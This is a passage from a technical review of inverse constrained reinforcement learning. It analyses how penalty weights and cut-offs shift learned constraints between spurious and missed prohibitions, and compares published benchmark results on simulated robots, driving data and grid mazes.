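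If both use the pair but the learner uses it more, ζ rises only when

δζ > (p_N − p_E)/(p_N + p_E)

The table shows how many times as often as the expert the learner can use the pair before ζ starts to fall.

| Starting value of ζ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 19.0 |

In this range, δ sets a tolerance for chance differences. If four of ten expert trajectories and six of ten learner trajectories cross a doorway, the learner uses it 1.5 times as often, a gap that could easily be luck. Starting from ζ = 0.5, the doorway stays open at δ = 0.5 but closes at δ = 0.1. This fits Anwar and colleagues' reason for the penalty, which is to prevent overfitting to limited data.

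The starting value matters because the balance point is unstable. For a learner that uses a pair twice as often as the expert, with δ at 0.5, the forces balance at ζ = 0.67. Any higher value rises to 1 and any lower value falls to 0. A new network usually starts near 0.5, so it would forbid this pair even though the expert uses it. When Peng and Billard ran the method of Anwar and colleagues on a simulated robot arm with two overlapping elliptical obstacles, the learned map also marked some demonstrated states as forbidden. They attribute such errors to the overlap between the expert's states and the learner's.

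In this simplified model, a higher δ would never cause a missed prohibition if the expert were flawless, because a flawless expert never uses a forbidden pair. Missed prohibitions appear once a network has to give neighbouring pairs similar values. Suppose a small region straddles the edge of an obstacle. The expert crosses the free half in 5% of trajectories, and the learner crosses one half or the other in 12%, which is 2.4 times as often. Starting from ζ = 0.5, the network forbids the whole region at δ = 0.5, including the free half, and permits the whole region at δ = 0.9, including the obstacle. An expert who occasionally breaks the rules would have a similar effect.

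### Why early mistakes can last

In practice, the nominal policy changes with ζ, using the pair less as ζ falls. If the expert uses the pair, p_N soon drops below p_E, and both terms then push ζ back up. If the expert never uses it, both terms fall to zero and ζ stays low, as on the harmless steps of the 50-step shortcut.

This makes the first few rounds important, because an untrained policy visits many harmless state-action pairs that the expert has no reason to visit, and the learner may forbid them before the policy has learned to pursue the reward. A higher δ slows the fall of ζ, which gives the policy time to stop visiting those pairs, but it can't make a pair allowed again once the learner has forbidden it.

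Generalization can still change ζ at states that no longer appear in the data. Peng and Billard warn that methods which discard old trajectories tend to forget forbidden regions from earlier rounds. To prevent this, they store every state classed as infeasible and include it in all later training. This preserves correct prohibitions, but it would also make an early mistake permanent. They keep only trajectories that outscore the demonstration, which should make such mistakes rarer by excluding most aimless trajectories.

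### If the penalty is a sum

The published penalty is a sum over trajectories, not an average. With N expert trajectories and K learner trajectories, the contribution of a pair becomes

(p_E − p_N) log ζ + δ(N p_E + K p_N) ζ

A pair that only the learner uses now becomes permitted whenever ζ exceeds 1/(δK). With ten learner trajectories (K = 10) and δ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.2, so a network that starts at ζ = 0.5 would forbid nothing, not even the bridge with the lion on it. With a single trajectory (K = 1), the threshold is 2, which ζ can never reach.

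A value of δ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages. The method learned prohibitions at δ = 0.5 and 0.6 in the published experiments, but this doesn't show which version the code uses, because on trajectories of 200 to 1,000 steps a penalty on the product of ζ may have been too weak to prevent prohibitions in either case.

### Separating the cut-off from the ranking

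The most direct measurements of how training terms affect both errors come from a method without δ, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual KKT learning. It trains on demonstrations alone and never runs a policy that might break the constraint. Its network gives each state-action pair a score ĉ. A positive score marks the pair as forbidden and a score of zero or less marks it as permitted, so a high ĉ means the opposite of a high ζ.

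One part of the training objective applies to the expert's data. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are standard tests of whether a solution to a constrained problem is locally optimal. The objective penalizes:

- any small change to a demonstrated step that would improve the reward without pushing against the constraint;
- positive scores on the expert's steps, with a weight of 10;
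- a constraint that influences the expert's choice at a step where its score is not zero, with a weight of 0.01;
- the absolute value of ĉ on the expert's steps, with a weight of 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues call the activity term.

The other part supplies examples of what to forbid. The method first trains a model on the expert's data to predict how the robot moves. It then takes stretches of 24 demonstrated steps, randomly perturbs the actions and uses the model to predict the outcome. If the perturbed version has a higher reward than the expert's, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as a likely violation. Training then raises that version's average score over the 24 steps above a positive margin.

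Raising the average also puts blame on harmless steps. Zhang and colleagues checked this against the true constraints of five simulated robots. At least 92% of the selected stretches contained a real violation, and between 75% and 100% of the individual states in them were forbidden. For HalfCheetah, whose constraint limits its position, 83% of the last steps in those stretches broke the constraint but none of the first steps did, because the robot needs time to reach the forbidden area. The first steps were therefore all false examples of violations.

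To separate the effects of the two parts, Zhang and colleagues trained the network with each part alone and with both. They then measured the admission rate on a fixed set of transitions from imperfect policies.

| Robot and constraint | True rate | Counterfactuals only | Expert-side terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77.4% | 0% | 99.2% | 68.1% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63.2% | 0% | 89.0% | 52.8% |
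| Hopper, foot angle | 45.3% | 0% | 58.6% | 24.1% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| Walker, forward speed | 25.9% | 0% | 69.2% | 20.3% |
| Mean distance from the true rate | | 0.526 | 0.232 | 0.123 |

When trained on counterfactuals alone, the network forbids everything, because nothing in that objective favors permitting anything. With only the expert-side terms, it permits too much in four of the five tasks. The full method comes closest on average to permitting the right amount, but it permits too little in every task, most of all in Hopper, where it permits about half as much as it should.

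An admission rate can also be right by accident, because spurious and missed prohibitions can cancel out. In the second Ant task, a mask that admitted 52.8% of the transitions at random would match the full method's rate but misclassify about 49% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden transition has a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the network ranks transitions, so moving the cut-off between permitted and forbidden doesn't change it.

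The mean AUC was 0.778 for counterfactuals alone, 0.564 for the expert-side terms alone and 0.749 for the full method. Counterfactuals alone therefore ranked transitions best, but the cut-off was so badly placed that it admitted none of them. Another version in the same ablation used only the feasibility and activity terms on the expert's data. Its admission rates differed from the true rates by 0.160 on average, a smaller error than with the full set of expert-side terms, but its mean AUC was 0.509, so it had learned almost nothing about which transitions to forbid.

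### What the activity term changes

The activity term tends to make the learned constraint less permissive. It keeps the expert's scores close to zero, so the demonstrations lie just inside the boundary and a slightly different state can easily cross it. Without the term, the network can give the expert's states strongly negative scores, which leaves more room between them and the boundary. Zhang and colleagues tested removing the term in a version that used counterfactuals and the feasibility term but not the optimality conditions.

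| Robot and constraint | Admission rate with the term | Without it | AUC with the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 2.3% | 9.5% | 0.768 | 0.804 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.1% | 28.1% | 0.444 | 0.446 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 8.8% | 44.5% | 0.614 | 0.574 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 0.9% | 6.4% | 0.635 | 0.636 |
| Walker, forward speed | 4.3% | 20.8% | 0.779 | 0.783 |

Removing the penalty raised the admission rate in every task, from 6% to 22% on average, while the mean AUC stayed at about 0.65. The penalty's weight mainly moves the cut-off along a ranking that other parts of the objective determine. A user could get much the same effect by training once and choosing a different cut-off, which takes far less computation than retraining for each weight.

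It is less clear that δ would behave this way. Counterfactual KKT learning generates its examples from the demonstrations and the motion model, so the examples do not depend on the constraint learned so far. In the alternating loop, by contrast, δ affects the constraint, which changes the policy that determines the next batch of data, so a different δ could also change the ranking. The ablation also compares only two weights, 0.1 and 0, and doesn't remove the activity term from the full method.

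### From admission rates to behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies using the learned masks, excluding every transition that a mask rejected, and counted the violating steps in each 1,000-step episode. The table compares the results with those of ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from stored data but needs extra trajectories that may contain violations.

| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | Counterfactuals only | Full method | Return, counterfactuals only | Return, full method |
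|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 16.6 | 2.8 | 246 | 1,130 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 163.4 | 15.3 | 276 | 2,449 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 2.1 | 17.6 | 112 | 454 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 0 | 54.3 | −3 | 2,338 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 0 | 74.3 | −6 | 410 |

The full method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE in all five tasks. HalfCheetah and Walker had no violations under counterfactuals alone, but only because they barely moved. Surprisingly, in the two Ant tasks, the mask that admitted nothing led to more violations than the full method, and more than ten times as many in the joint-speed task. The mask probably left the policy with so little data to learn from that it behaved erratically. If so, prohibiting more can increase violations by removing examples the policy needs to learn how to move.

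Changing how the method selects counterfactuals also shifted the balance between reward and violations. By default, it keeps every perturbed stretch that beats the expert. When Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the best-scoring quarter, HalfCheetah's return rose from 2,338 to 2,735 and its violations from 54.3 to 84.6. Return and violations also rose in Hopper and Walker. In the two Ant tasks, however, violations rose and return fell.

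### A maze score that fixes the forbidden area

In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang and colleagues directly compared the region forbidden by the learned constraint with the region forbidden by the true one. They used intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both constraints forbid divided by the area that at least one forbids. The full method had an average IoU of 0.707, while ICSDICE averaged 0.425 and a third method, SMODICE, averaged 0.379.

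To put the methods on a common scale, the evaluation marks the highest-scoring 15% of each method's grid as forbidden. Every map then forbids the same area, regardless of how much the training objective would have forbidden. The score measures whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place, but not whether the method forbids too much. If the true region also covers 15% of the grid, the area wrongly forbidden must equal the area missed.

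The 15% cut-off also limits the highest possible score. If the true region covered 30% of the grid, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.5. The full method scored 0.815 in the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, which is possible only if the true region covers between 12% and 18% of the grid. The cut-off was therefore close to the region's true size in that maze, but a user without the true map would have to guess what cut-off to use.

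When routes were planned with the learned maps, the share of time spent in forbidden areas fell from 14–21% with ICSDICE to 4–9% with the full method. Routes planned with the true map scored slightly lower than the full method's in all four mazes, for example −68.3 against −62.4 in the zigzag maze. A route that outscores the true map's has usually crossed a forbidden area, which suggests that missed prohibitions affected these plans more than spurious ones did. The admission rates for the five robots showed the opposite.

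### Published sweeps

Apart from the maps that Anwar and colleagues drew for the two bridges, no published study appears to vary δ alone and report both errors. The closest is *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), which uses ICRL and variational ICRL as baselines on simulated robots that must avoid hazards. For each task, it tests δ from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, but reports results only for the best value.

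The chosen values of δ cover the whole range. On one navigation task with 40 human demonstrations, the best δ for ICRL was 0.7 with one set of training parameters and 0.1 with another. The first version earned a reward of 23.2 with a safety cost of 62.6, almost the same as an unconstrained policy with the same parameters. The second earned −0.5 with a safety cost of 42.8. The first seems to have learned hardly any constraint, and the second gave up nearly all the reward, so δ alone did not determine which error dominated.

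The variational runs used both a permissive prior and δ. All nine configurations in the study had a prior mean of 0.9, and the best one used Beta(9, 1). Two tasks have results for several numbers of demonstrations, each with its own tuned δ. Sorted by δ, they look like this:

| Task | δ | Demonstrations | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.1 | 80 | 0.4 | 33.0 |
| Navigation | 0.2 | 320 | 12.8 | 54.8 |
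| Navigation | 0.6 | 40 | 21.9 | 63.0 |
| Navigation | 0.7 | 160 | 21.1 | 62.9 |
| Pushing a box | 0.1 | 40 | −9.1 | 55.8 |
| Pushing a box | 0.2 | 320 | −7.2 | 97.1 |
| Pushing a box | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 | 145.7 |
| Pushing a box | 0.6 | 80 | −0.6 | 195.6 |

Higher values of δ generally go with more reward and more violations, as expected if δ makes the constraint more permissive. The evidence is only suggestive, because the demonstrations also change from row to row, each row averages three random seeds, and some costs vary by more than their mean. ICRL trained with the same parameters shows no such pattern. On the navigation task, its cost was 42.8 in one run with δ at 0.1 and 6.6 in another.

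Peng and Billard did vary an equivalent setting in their method, which has no δ. The method classes a state on a high-reward trajectory as forbidden if its average distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold forbids more states, and a threshold of zero forbids nearly every state that was not demonstrated. Peng and Billard varied the threshold for a robot arm reaching around tall cylinders, measured the violation rate per step and the IoU, and concluded that performance depends fairly strongly on the threshold.

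On the same task, their method found 94% of the truly forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it forbade were truly forbidden. For every 100 truly forbidden points, it missed about 6 and wrongly forbade about 104 others. The resulting policy broke the constraint on 0.5% of steps. By the cost rule above, this balance makes sense for a robot near fragile objects with plenty of free space, but much less sense in a crowded workspace.

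Baert and colleagues varied a different weight, which rewards randomness in the policy. They tried 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 on five simulated robots, and the middle value gave the highest reward on four of them. For Ant, reward rose from 5,985 to 7,338 and then fell to 6,057 as the weight increased. They suggest that a policy with too little randomness overfits to the demonstrations, while one with too much is less effective. This weight changes the policy as well as the constraint, so the results do not show how many prohibitions were spurious.

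### Setting the strength without violation labels

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* chose δ by comparing the reduction in true safety cost with the loss of reward. Someone who needs to learn a constraint usually can't measure violations of it, so this kind of tuning works only in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues list environment-dependent loss weights as a limitation of their method and suggest choosing them automatically.

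One alternative is to start from a belief about the size of the forbidden region, which is how Peng and Billard describe their distance threshold. When all the inputs are positions, the threshold is roughly the physical distance the demonstrations keep from the obstacle. For HalfCheetah, whose inputs mix positions, angles and speeds, they rescaled the inputs and guessed that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits were infeasible, which gave a threshold of 2.6. They argue that some such parameter is unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the demonstrations. The confidence level of Subramanian and colleagues also needs no violation labels, but the user has to decide how much caution is enough.

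A user who knows the form of the constraint can avoid much of the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a limit on a robot's position, where only the location of the boundary was unknown. The true boundary was at −3. From one demonstration, a solver based on the KKT conditions placed it at −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, which wrongly forbids 0.95 units of free space for Ant. With the same known form, ICSDICE placed the boundary at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, forbidding 1.77 units too much, and at −3.99 for Ant, forbidding 0.99 units too little.

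The demonstrations provide two checks on δ. If the learned policy earns more reward than a near-perfect expert, it must be breaking a real constraint, so δ is too high. If the learned constraint forbids part of a demonstration that the learner did not train on, δ is probably too low. The likelihood of held-out demonstrations is a poorer guide, because if the expert always takes the same route, forbidding every other route also raises that likelihood.

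Neither check can detect a spurious prohibition in a place where the expert would never go, such as the top row of the three-by-three grid. A single demonstration with the goal in the top-right corner would reveal the prohibition in the top row.

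## What benchmarks show about spurious and missed prohibitions

Most benchmarks score the policy trained on a learned constraint, not the constraint itself, so a spurious prohibition somewhere the policy has no reason to visit doesn't change the scores. Researchers who have mapped the learned constraint directly have usually found that it forbids too much. On simulated robots, where researchers have mostly counted violations, it seems to forbid too little. Part of this difference comes from how they measure the errors.

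### What the usual scores can detect

The violation rate and the feasible reward depend on which states the policy visits. In the grid below, an agent starts at S and moves up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching G. Crosses mark the two cells that are truly forbidden.

```
X   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
S   .   X   .   G
```

The straight route takes four moves but enters a forbidden cell. The best permitted route goes through the middle row, takes six moves and earns 4. The table shows the scores of a policy that always takes the best route under the learned constraint.

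| Cells the learned constraint forbids | Missed | Spurious | Violation rate | Feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true cells | 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Only the cell between S and G | 1 | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| The cell between S and G, and the four permitted cells in the top row | 1 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| Both true cells and the centre of the middle row | 0 | 1 | 0% | 2 |
| Only the top-left corner | 1 | 0 | 100% | −1 |

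The third constraint misclassifies five of the 15 cells and still gets perfect scores, while the fourth misclassifies only one and loses half the reward. The scores measure how much harm the errors do on this task, so they are a poor guide to how a constraint will perform when the goal moves.

The scores also depend on how well the policy was trained. Liu and colleagues note that the usual training method cannot guarantee that a policy obeys its constraints, so a policy may violate the true constraint even if the learned one is correct. Likewise, the reward may be low because the robot never learned to walk properly. Their benchmark includes a fairer baseline, a policy trained in the same way on the true constraint.

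Definitions of feasible reward vary too. Liu and colleagues and Hugessen and colleagues count the reward collected before the first violation, while Subramanian and colleagues count the reward from trajectories without any violation. Suppose a policy earns 100 points per trajectory at a steady rate and breaks the constraint halfway through every second one. The first definition gives an average of 75. The second gives 100 if the average leaves out the violating trajectories, or 50 if they count as zero.

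Violation rates per step and per trajectory can also differ widely. A policy that breaks the constraint on 0.5% of its steps might do so in only 0.5% of its trajectories, if it spends those trajectories entirely in the forbidden area. If violations instead occur independently at each step, 39% of 100-step trajectories contain at least one.

### A shared benchmark

Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so recordings of real drivers cannot show whether a learner has found the right ones. Liu and colleagues therefore added known constraints to existing environments. They trained an expert on each one and used only the trajectories without violations as demonstrations.

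Five of the environments simulate robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with a limit on the robot's position along one axis. The half-cheetah, the four-legged ant and the two-legged walker may not go further back than −3. The swimmer may not go further forward than 0.5, and a cart balancing a pole may not go further left than −0.015. Liu and colleagues chose limits that an unconstrained agent would break to earn more reward, which makes the violation rate informative.

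The robot tasks are much less sensitive to spurious prohibitions. A half-cheetah whose learned constraint forbids everything behind its starting point can still run forwards, so it would lose little reward. The exception is the pendulum task, where the cart earns 1 point per step to the left of −0.01 and only 0.1 to the right of 0, so the best permitted place to stay is a strip 0.005 units wide beside the forbidden area. Even a small error in the learned constraint therefore leads to violations or lost reward, depending on whether the constraint is too loose or too strict.

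The driving environments use HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, which Liu and colleagues split into 3,041 short scenarios. The learner controls one car and observes 76 features, such as its speed and the distance to nearby vehicles. One environment limits speed to 40 metres per second, and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres.

These limits are looser than ordinary safe driving. At the recordings' average speed of about 30 metres per second, a two-second gap is about 60 metres. Liu and colleagues tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even an agent that knew the rule often left the road to keep its distance. They also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but many cars in the recordings were already going faster at the start.

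The last environments are four seven-by-seven grid maps, small enough to compare the learned and true constraints cell by cell. In every environment, Liu and colleagues tested the original neural ICRL method with its trajectory penalty, their own variational ICRL, a binary classifier, and a method based on GAIL that subtracts a penalty from the reward.

### Too many prohibitions on the grids

On the grids, the learned constraints differed considerably from the true ones and in most settings forbade too many cells, even though every method except the GAIL-based one learned a policy that closely matched the expert's. Both ICRL and variational ICRL include a term that favours small constraints, but Liu and colleagues judged its effect to be limited and saw much room for improvement.

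This is the most direct published test of whether these terms lead to the least restrictive constraint. The result is consistent with the fact that the penalty does not directly affect cells that neither the expert nor the learner visits.

Liu and colleagues published maps of the learned constraints but did not count the wrong cells, so the size of the error is hard to compare across methods. Comparing the learned maps with the true ones shows that the penalty did not do enough. But Liu and colleagues did not run the same learners without it, so the results don't show how many more cells the learners would otherwise have forbidden.

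### Missed prohibitions on robots and roads

The results on the robot and driving tasks were nearly the opposite. Each table cell shows the share of test trajectories with a violation, followed by the feasible reward.

| Task | GAIL-based | Classifier | ICRL with trajectory penalty | Variational ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
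| Pendulum | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14% / −19.1 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Driving, minimum gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

ICRL with the trajectory penalty violated the true constraint in 40% of half-cheetah runs, 73% of pendulum runs and 88% of swimmer runs. The rates for variational ICRL were 0%, 39% and 59%. Averaged over the five robots, ICRL had the highest violation rate, at 44%, compared with 38% for the classifier, 28% for the GAIL-based method and 21% for variational ICRL. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute this ranking to the penalty.

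The same method, ICRL, may also have been too strict on the ant task, where it had no violations but earned 37% less reward than variational ICRL. Spurious prohibitions would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that learned to walk less well.

No method did well on the pendulum task, the only robot task that is sensitive to errors in both directions. A cart that balanced its pole to the right of 0 for the full 100 steps would earn 10 points without going near the limit. The best method averaged 6.6 points and violated the constraint in 39% of runs.

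The walker's low rewards are probably weak evidence about constraints. The four methods earned between 28 and 127, while Subramanian and colleagues later set reward targets of 1,000 to 2,000 on a version with added noise and episodes twice as long. An episode ends when the robot falls over, and the earlier walkers probably fell early regardless of their constraints.

It is also hard to tell how stable these rates are. Liu and colleagues trained five models per method, so a rate of 40% could mean that two models always violated the constraint or that all five violated it 40% of the time. Their significance test compares repeated runs of individual trained models, so it does not account for differences between training runs. For the robots, the spreads beside the violation rates, such as 0.40 ± 0.24, are close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, so they do not appear to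 measure how much the trained models differed.

The GAIL-based method had the lowest violation rate and the worst reward in both driving tasks. It broke the speed limit in 14% of runs and the minimum gap in 19%, but its rewards were −19.1 and −17.0, while every other method scored between −0.9 and 4.6. Its cars left the road far more often than the other methods' cars. A car that has left the road has little chance to speed or follow too closely, so the method's low violation rate is not good evidence that it learned the right rule.

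All four methods also had trouble preventing collisions, especially in the task with a minimum gap. When Liu and colleagues imposed both driving constraints at once, rewards fell sharply while the violation rates stayed about the same. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because the true constraint was stricter in this test, and the scores do not show how much of the loss came from spurious prohibitions.

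### Why the grids and the robots seem to disagree

The grid maps show every spurious prohibition, but the robot scores show only those that lower the policy's reward. A robot's learned constraint could therefore have as many spurious prohibitions as a grid's without anyone noticing. The learner could also make both errors at once, permitting part of the forbidden area and forbidding free space elsewhere.

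Direct measurements on robots support this explanation. In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, the full method permitted too few transitions in all five robot tasks, yet the resulting policies still broke the true constraints. For the robot arm that Peng and Billard tested, about half of the points the learner forbade were actually permitted. The policy broke the constraint on only 0.5% of steps, so the violation rate alone would have made the learned constraint look nearly perfect.

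To examine the constraints that variational ICRL learned for the robots, Liu and colleagues plotted the average cost against the robot's position. These plots can show whether the cost rises near the true limit. But they average over speeds and postures, so they can hide a prohibition on one movement at a position the robot is allowed to occupy.

The simple shape of the true constraints also limits what the robot results can show. Peng and Billard point out that earlier neural methods were mostly tested on a straight limit in one dimension, such as x ≥ −3, and found that those methods did relatively poorly on curved obstacles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints are simple but argue that the task is still hard because the learner has to find the relevant feature among dozens and then the exact threshold.

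### Flawed demonstrations and noisy movement

Liu and colleagues also tested imperfect demonstrations by adding random actions during recording, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less feasible reward. The GAIL-based method and the classifier deteriorated most. ICRL with the trajectory penalty was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

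More missed prohibitions are expected, because all four methods treat whatever the expert does as permitted. The fall in feasible reward is not evidence of spurious prohibitions here, since violating a constraint earlier also cuts off the reward.

Hugessen and colleagues repeated the half-cheetah test with the same flawed demonstrations. Their simplified method earned more reward than ICRL at all three levels, but only the difference at 20% was statistically significant. Both methods had violation rates near zero, even though Liu and colleagues had reported 40% for ICRL with clean demonstrations.

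The choice of average may explain part of this difference. Hugessen and colleagues plotted the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging. With five training runs, one run that always breaks the constraint would not affect this score. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance, but the worst run may matter most for safety.

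In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods were generally robust to the noise until its standard deviation reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even lowered the violation rates of ICRL and the classifier. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stricter learned constraints, so the lower rates may have come with more spurious prohibitions.

### Scores of later methods

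Later studies mostly kept the same kinds of scores, although a few measured the learned constraint as well.

| Method | How researchers scored the policy | How they scored the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified ICRL (2024) | Violation rate and feasible reward | Not scored |
| Confidence-aware ICRL (2024) | Violation rate and reward | Calibration on 500 trajectories |
| ICSDICE (2024), as tested in 2026 | Violating steps and return | Overlap with the true forbidden area in mazes |
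| SafeQIL (2026) | Safety cost and reward | Learns no explicit constraint |
| Multi-objective constraint inference (2026) | Not scored | Precision, recall, false-positive rate and squared error |

Hugessen and colleagues tested their simplified method on Liu and colleagues' five robot tasks. The basic version, which clips the learned costs, had a lower violation rate than ICRL on all four summary statistics, significantly so on at least three. The version with all the adjustments also earned significantly more feasible reward than ICRL on all four statistics.

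Replacing clipping with an L2 penalty on the expert's costs raised the reward and slightly raised the violation rate, though the increase in violations was not significant. One would expect both changes from a looser constraint, but Hugessen and colleagues measured only policies, so they cannot say which prohibitions disappeared.

Their comparison with ICRL also used different algorithms to train the policy. Their method used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past experience and rewards varied behaviour, while the ICRL baseline used PPO. When they rebuilt ICRL with SAC, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently across the robots. The training algorithm can evidently change the scores a great deal, so a gap between two methods may not come from their constraints.

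Subramanian and colleagues provide the clearest published trade-off between caution and reward. They trained confidence-aware ICRL on the walker with 150 demonstrations, and both the violation rate and the reward fell as the confidence level rose from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. In a second test at 80% confidence, the reward rose as they increased the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 and 300, while the final violation rate stayed below 20%. This suggests that the extra data removed some spurious prohibitions without causing many harmful missed prohibitions.

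The method also had fewer violations and higher rewards than the older baselines in most tasks, but its violation rate on the pendulum task remained high. These comparisons used movement noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the level at which Liu and colleagues saw the older methods begin to fail. The advantage may therefore be smaller in environments with less noise.

Uncertainty-aware ICRL, Xu and Liu's method that adds generated trajectories to the data, is also designed for noisy environments and few demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes how the method separates the environment's randomness from the learner's lack of data and uses both to learn constraints that account for risk. A more cautious constraint can lower the violation rate by forbidding more, so a test of this approach also needs to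 measure spurious prohibitions.

### SafeQIL on tasks with human demonstrations

The same 2026 paper introduces SafeQIL, which learns a safe policy without first learning a constraint. A network estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent receives the normal reward. In unfamiliar ones, it mostly receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of that probability, so a state with a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3 points. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than a comparable demonstrated one. (The published formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one, although the text describes it as the closest.)

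The tests used four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, with 40 human demonstrations per task. The table gives the average reward, followed by the safety cost. It includes two ICRL configurations and an unconstrained SAC agent.

| Task | Unconstrained | ICRL, two configurations | Variational ICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 27.5 / 49.2 | 23.2 / 62.6 and −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
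| Circling within a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 28.4 / 177.9 and 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.3 / 222.0 and −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.0 / 203.1 and 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

In the button task, the human earned a reward of 14.1 with no safety cost, which shows how much reward is possible without any violation. Variational ICRL earned −14.1 and still had a cost of 34.7. Unconstrained PPO earned 11.7, so the training algorithm was able to do the task. The learned constraint apparently blocked useful behaviour while still allowing some dangerous behaviour, although PPO may also have had trouble with the constrained version of the problem.

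Variational ICRL did much better in the circling task, where the only constraint is a boundary. Its reward was slightly higher than the human's, and its cost was 5.5, compared with 392.2 for the unconstrained agent. A method that handles one boundary well can evidently still fail when there are many obstacles or objects to move.

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained agent's, depending on the task. But it never matched the human's zero cost, and it earned less reward than the human in every task except circling. An ablation on the navigation task is less clear than the paper suggests. Removing the limit on the value of unfamiliar actions lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0, but raised the spread across three training runs from 2.7 to 14.0. The limit seems to have made the results more consistent, but not safer on average.

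### Measuring the constraint itself

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether their network's feasibility estimates were well calibrated, using 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories per robot. They sorted the trajectories into five groups by estimated feasibility and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its trajectories that the network classified correctly. Confidence-aware ICRL had a smaller calibration error than variational ICRL on four robots and about the same error on the pendulum.

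A well-calibrated network can still make many errors of either kind. If it gave every trajectory a feasibility of 0.51, it would classify all 500 as feasible and be right half the time. Its calibration error would be only 0.01, even though it had missed every infeasible trajectory.

ICSDICE, which Quan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids exploration during training by learning from two fixed datasets, one from the expert and one from policies that may have broken the constraint. The method constructs a distribution of behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's and uses it to identify unsafe regions. The alternating loop makes the same inference, but from new trial runs.

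The maze scores that Zhang and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how much of the area each method forbade was spurious. If the true forbidden areas also covered about 15% of each maze, the spurious share was roughly 40% for ICSDICE and roughly 17% for their own method.

Bayesian constraint inference lets researchers report both errors without choosing a single cut-off. On a grid, Papadimitriou's method gives a probability distribution over constraint sets, from which one can calculate the probability that each cell is forbidden. If missing a prohibition is ten times as bad as adding a spurious one, it makes sense to forbid every cell with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. Repeating the test at several cut-offs would show how many more prohibitions are missed as the number of spurious ones falls.

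The distribution also contains information that the separate cell probabilities lose. Of the three sets that remained possible in the earlier five-by-five grid, one forbade the first doubtful cell, one forbade the second, and one forbade both. If the three sets are equally likely, each cell has a two-thirds chance of being forbidden. A cut-off of 0.5 forbids both cells and adds 0.67 spurious prohibitions on average. A cut-off of 0.7 permits both and misses 1.33 true prohibitions on average. Neither cut-off can express the rule that at least one of the two cells is forbidden.

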